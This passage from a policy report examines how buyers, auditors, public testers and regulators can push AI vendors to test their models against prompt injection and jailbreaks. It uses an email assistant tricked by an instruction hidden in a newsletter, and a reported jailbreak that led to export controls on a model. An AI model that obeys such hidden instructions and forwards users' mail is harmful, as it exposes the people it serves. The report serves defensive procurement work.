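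Customers may never see the results, because the reports go to the board committee and none of these accounts mentions a duty to publish them or share them with buyers. Yet Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The audits may also not cover the newsletter attack. The Accord focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, so an auditor could examine all of these without testing how a model responds to an instruction hidden in an email.

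An agency could make better use of the Accord by requiring the auditor's report as a condition of purchase, under a confidentiality agreement. If the email assistant runs on a signatory's model, the agency could then check who tested the model, which version they tested and whether they tried prompt injection. Desai recommends that buyers also ask what the assessor left out. A reseller may not be able to get the report, which is another reason for GSA to deal with the developers directly.

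### Tests by the buyer or a shared public tester

An agency that does its own testing of the email assistant has a better reason to find weaknesses, because its mail is at risk. This incentive is strongest before the purchase. Once thousands of employees depend on the assistant, the officials who chose it may prefer not to learn that it is easy to attack. FedRAMP faced similar pressure when it approved Microsoft's GCC High, which agencies were already using.

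Separate testing is also wasteful. The sample requirement's search for new attacks costs about $30,000, so 50 agencies that each commissioned one for the same product would spend about $1.5 million. A shared tester could attack the product once and leave each agency to check its own permissions and connected files. It also wouldn't depend on the vendor for repeat business.

On March 18, 2026, GSA and CAISI announced a partnership to improve how US agencies evaluate AI before and after they start using it. The partnership will support USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try AI tools. According to MeriTalk, CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks, test tools in real federal workflows, and help write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* (2026) reports that the partners also hope to reduce duplicated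 work.

*GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. The platform was free at first, but GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that GSA planned to charge agencies for it from fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. It is better to charge buyers than vendors, although fees might discourage small agencies from using the platform.

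The announcements don't mention prompt injection or a maximum attack success rate, and the partners do not appear to have published any attack results from this work. CAISI has the skills to run such tests, since it has published attack tests of DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2. But a test of a chat tool on USAi would not show what happens when an outside vendor's assistant can read and forward an agency's mail.

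A public tester has its own biases. GSA wants to help agencies adopt AI "faster" as well as more securely, and a bad result would slow adoption. The commerce secretary used CAISI's DeepSeek results to promote American AI, which might make CAISI reluctant to embarrass an American developer. Publishing the methods and results for every product, except details of attacks that still work, would make such favouritism easier to spot.

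### What happens after a failed test

The mildest consequence of a failed test is a deadline for repairs. If the vendor misses it, the buyer can switch off the affected function or suspend the whole product, as GSA's clause allows, and eventually terminate the contract. Publishing the result can hurt the vendor more than losing one order because other customers will read it. Publishing can also help attackers, so the buyer should normally wait until the vendor has fixed the weakness.

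In Gujarat, the regulator's penalties ranged from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. It saved the harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit, and Duflo and colleagues think this is why the dirtiest plants cleaned up most. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator hadn't acted on them.

A vendor's decision to look for weaknesses in its own product also depends on what happens when it finds one. To illustrate the incentives with invented figures, suppose a full search of the email assistant costs $30,000, there is a 50% chance that the assistant has a serious weakness, and a repair costs $20,000. If the vendor doesn't look, there is a 30% chance that somebody else finds any weakness that exists. The order is worth $400,000, and for simplicity the vendor loses all of it if the agency cancels.

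| What the agency does about a serious weakness | Vendor's average cost if it doesn't look | Vendor's average cost if it looks and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $40,000 |
| Cancels the order, whoever found the weakness | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Cancels the order unless the vendor reported and repaired the weakness first | $60,000 | $40,000 |

If a failure has no consequence, the vendor saves $40,000 by not looking for one. Automatic cancellation makes an honest search even less attractive, and a larger penalty would discourage it further. Only the third rule makes it cheaper for the vendor to look and report what it finds.

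Under the second rule, the vendor could also search for a weakness, repair it and tell nobody. The agency would still get a safer assistant, but other vendors would learn nothing. If the repair took months, the vendor would have a written record of a weakness it was hiding from its customer, so its lawyers might reasonably advise it not to commission the search at all.

### The False Claims Act

Under the False Claims Act, a vendor that knowingly makes false claims for federal money can already owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth and deliberate ignorance, so a vendor risks liability if it signs an attestation without trying to verify it. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

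MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, is an example from cybersecurity. By the Justice Department's account, the company told the Pentagon in January 2021 that it had scored 104 for its use of required security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which a whistleblower received $851,000.

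The consultant did its job well, but the bad score became evidence against the client, which might make a cynical contractor reluctant to hire one. MORSECORP made its trouble much worse by leaving the false score in place for almost a year after learning the truth. The act also gives companies some reason to come forward, because a court can reduce triple damages to double if a company reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, before any legal action has begun, and cooperates fully.

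The act punishes false statements, so its value to an agency depends on what the vendor has to state. "Our assistant is secure" is probably too vague for anyone to prove false. A whistleblower could easily contradict a specific statement, such as "An outside team spent 100 hours attacking version 4.2 and found two attacks that worked, and we have since fixed both weaknesses." The agency should require specific statements like this and make clear that payment depends on them. It should also promise not to cancel the contract over a weakness that the vendor reports within a few days and fixes on time, but reserve the right to cancel if it discovers one that the vendor knew about and hid.

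## How much leverage buyers have over AI vendors

A vendor will worry about losing a contract only if the lost revenue would matter to it or if other customers would notice. Any one federal contract is a small share of a leading AI developer's revenue, but a small company that builds an email assistant on one of the developer's models might not survive losing one. An agency can therefore ask much more of the small company, even though the developer has more control over how well the model itself resists attack.

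### Federal contracts are small beside vendors' revenue

Vincent reports that in 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four leading AI developers, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $200 million in about 22 hours. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in late November, and at that rate OpenAI takes in the same amount in about a day and a half.

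The comparison is crude because the $200 million is a ceiling on what the Pentagon may spend over the life of a contract, not a yearly payment. If the Pentagon spent the full amount over two years, it would pay $100 million a year, or 0.2% of OpenAI's current revenue. The contracts were a larger share of vendors' revenue when the Pentagon signed them, because AI revenue has grown quickly since. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*).

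Some federal deals earn vendors almost nothing, so threatening to cancel them gives an agency little financial leverage. GSA's OneGov programme negotiates prices for the whole government, and under a deal announced in August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to agencies for $1 per agency for a year. OpenAI presumably accepted that price because it hoped for larger sales later or valued having the government as a customer. Agencies therefore did have something to bargain with, and the best time to ask for red-team results was before they adopted the product.

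Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that Anthropic still relies heavily on federal contracts, but gives no figure. This is hard to believe, because even if federal AI spending had tripled from the $3.3 billion that Schoemaker reports for 2022, and all of it went to OpenAI and Anthropic, it would be less than 8% of their combined revenue. Federal agencies could still get attention at that level of spending if they all made the same demands, but they rarely do.

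Suppose the email assistant's vendor, by contrast, has ten employees and $2 million in annual revenue. The agency's $400,000 order would be a fifth of that revenue, so the vendor would probably accept quite demanding terms to keep it. But the vendor can't retrain the model, which belongs to someone else. The agency therefore has the most leverage over filters and other protections around the model, and these are the least likely to spread to other customers.

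### Companies supply most of the money

Companies provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue as of June, and more than 1,000 of them paid over $1 million a year, according to the investment data firm PitchBook (2026). TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that by the end of October, 11,900 customers paid over $100,000 a year and annualized revenue was about $81 billion. With so many large customers, hardly any has much bargaining power alone. A hospital chain that pays $1 million a year, for example, provides about 1/81,000 of Anthropic's revenue.

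Buyers together have plenty of leverage over AI vendors, but they may not use it for security. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that companies are becoming worried about their AI spending. It cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Customers worried about spending will probably ask for lower prices before they ask for red-team reports.

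Leverage also depends on whether customers can leave, and there is little public data on how often they do. PitchBook conservatively estimates Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend 40% more in total, even counting those who left or cut back. Departures can't have been large compared with this growth, but there could still have been many of them.

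The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI and others. His reasons include customers' dislike of several Claude models, an impressive rival from OpenAI, and a new rule requiring Anthropic to keep customers' data longer. If this is right, companies move their spending when they dislike a product or its terms. However, this is one commentator's view, and his reasons do not include customers finding Claude easy to attack.

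### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon used its leverage as a large buyer to press Anthropic to remove limits on how the military used its models, not to make them more robust to attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until a Friday in February to comply or lose its $200 million contract.

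In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic supported all lawful national security uses but wanted to keep two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that current models are too unreliable for such weapons, and it let the deadline pass.

President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never publicly applied to an American company. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the designation covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, so most customers were unaffected. Defense Secretary Hegseth had threatened a much broader order that would bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

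The courts have since split over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic, which were made under different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco called one "unlawful retaliation" and also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a Washington appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority worried that overly constrained models could shut down during a military operation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects it to agree.

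Anthropic has not publicly given up either exception. It offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, and to keep supplying its models "at nominal cost" while the military moved to other products. The Pentagon instead got its terms from other companies, announcing agreements in May with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". A buyer can therefore get the terms it requires from other vendors even when it can't persuade the one that refused.

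Anthropic says the exclusion still cost it billions of dollars in business. Because it is suing the government, it has an incentive to choose a high figure. But if the figure is roughly right, the loss was at least ten times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract, so most of it must have come from other customers. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The government's greatest leverage over a large developer seems to be its influence on the developer's other customers.

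Even this did not change a policy that Anthropic defended as a matter of principle. Developers would probably be less opposed to a demand for better resistance to hidden instructions, because they want that too and refusing would look terrible. They would argue instead about the cost and how to test for it. A determined buyer may therefore be able to achieve more on adversarial robustness than this dispute suggests.

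The Pentagon has not used similar pressure to get models tested against attack. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said at a newspaper's conference in June that AI companies have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about how people could turn their models into weapons, but this was not a contract term (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

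### The order that took Fable 5 offline

A different part of the government got Anthropic to add a new safeguard within three weeks, without buying anything. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to selected organisations only. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

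The order came after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Its seriousness is still disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that the jailbreak unlocked the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration involved only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

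Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read the research and sided with Anthropic. She wrote that it was "not a jailbreak" and showed only abilities that defenders need (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. But Anthropic showed Moussouris the findings, and the government did not publish its order or its evidence, so outsiders have heard Anthropic's side in far more detail than the government's.

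Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but says every other model it tried could do this too. The company still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic agreed with the Commerce Department on new guardrails and classifiers. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

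Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to some new models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government testing. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could discover it. A buyer could use such a scale to decide which failures should trigger a repair deadline and which should end the contract.

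These two cases don't show that legal force works and purchasing power doesn't, because they differ in other important ways. The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and frighten other customers, whereas the Commerce Department's order cut off every user of the company's newest models. The Pentagon also wanted Anthropic to abandon a principle, while the fix for Fable 5 was a technical change that the company had no reason to oppose. Both cases involve Anthropic in the same year, ahead of a stock market listing. Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have endangered that listing.

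The Fable 5 case shows that a large developer can build and release a targeted safeguard in 18 days, including negotiations, when its newest product is at stake. The 14-day repair deadline in the sample requirement for the email assistant therefore looks demanding but not unreasonable. Because Anthropic changed the product it sells to everyone, all Fable 5 users got the new classifier and its false alarms.

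The case is much weaker evidence that pressure makes a model harder to attack in general, because the 99% figure covers only one technique. Anthropic had also done most of the work before the order. It doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch, and its own teams, outside companies and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to break them. Anthropic says it did this to prevent misuse by hackers and doesn't mention a purchase requirement.

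Sudden orders may discourage testing. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government or might keep more models to themselves. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, and that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries. So far Anthropic has promised officials more information and invited outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. But the worry is reasonable, since automatic cancellation discourages vendors from looking for weaknesses in the same way. A contract that sets the test, deadline and penalty in advance would avoid much of the problem.

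### Have buyers changed how vendors test AI?

There is little direct evidence that buyers influence how AI vendors test their models against attack. Developers publish results on jailbreaks and prompt injection, pay for contests and let outsiders attack their models. But no major AI developer appears to have publicly said it started or expanded such tests to win a contract or because a customer required them. Contract negotiations are usually private, so some developers may have done so without announcing it. Developers also have other reasons to test, including fear of misuse, bad publicity and new laws.

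The clearest case of customers changing a developer's security measures involves Anthropic's data retention. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses objected. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a new system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 of them, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

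Under the new system, customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans the data for signs of serious misuse, but sends any warnings to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic doesn't charge for this. The Stack reports that OpenAI had made a similar change a month earlier. So when enough large customers want the same thing, developers will rebuild part of their security arrangements within months.

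None of these customers seems to have asked for attack tests. They objected to who would review the data, not to the review itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic notes that the options don't change how the model behaves, so they would not make an email assistant better at ignoring a hidden instruction. The automated scan looks for things like stolen login details and attempts to develop cyberattacks, and it might miss a newsletter that causes the assistant to forward one employee's mail.

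Buyers' leverage can also reduce resistance to attack, and customers' demands have temporarily weakened one of Anthropic's protections. Anthropic introduced its 30-day data retention rule partly to investigate jailbreaks, but acknowledged in June that the rule hurt its relationships with customers. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, without any data retention. These customers have good reasons to guard confidential records, but without retention Anthropic has less chance of spotting an attack that unfolds over several days.

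Anthropic's sales material suggests that these priorities are common. On its *Claude Enterprise* page, the company tells buyers that the product meets the "data retention, access, and audit policies that typically block adoption", a list that doesn't include resistance to attack. If customers regularly refused to buy without a prompt injection test, a sales page would be a natural place to advertise one.

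Governments have influenced testing more directly when they did it themselves. In a post on its work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic says their tests "materially improved the security of our systems". The collaboration was voluntary and neither institute was buying a product, which suggests that skilled testers can get a developer to fix things without threatening its revenue. That is encouraging for buyers whose contracts are too small to give them much leverage.

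An agency with little leverage should probably start with demands the developer can meet with almost no effort, such as providing copies of results it already has. The Senate bill from Banks and Gillibrand takes this approach. AI companies with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more would have to report past evasions of their safeguards, disclose weaknesses in a model within seven days of judging them material, and certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate. The bill would make it harder for companies to conceal successful attacks, though it wouldn't require anyone to test a model by attacking it.

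### Open-weight models may have no seller

The agency has no leverage over a model's developer if the email assistant runs on an open-weight model that the vendor downloaded for free. The developer gets no money from the sale, may not know about it, and has no duties under GSA's clause.

The agency can still contractually bind the company that runs the model. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model changes only when somebody replaces it, so a red team's results stay relevant for longer than they would for a model that its developer updates every month. However, attackers have just as long to study the same copy. If the tests reveal a weakness in the model itself, a ten-person vendor may lack the skills to retrain it. Its realistic choices are then to add more protection around the model or switch to another one.

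Some companies that publish open-weight models also want government business. Nvidia, for example, was one of eight companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon in May. A buyer could require such a company to support its open model as part of the deal, including with fixes for newly discovered attacks. The fixes would help everyone who downloads the improved version but would not change copies already in use.

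Open-weight models also limit how much any requirement can reduce misuse. The Commerce Department could force Fable 5 offline in an evening because Anthropic controlled the servers. In Anthropic's tests, one of the weaker models that matched Fable 5's reported results was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models for download. No agency can recall the downloaded copies, and a hacker who uses one isn't bound by a contract. Requirements work better for an agency protecting its own mail, because it can refuse to connect an assistant that fails its tests, whoever made the model.
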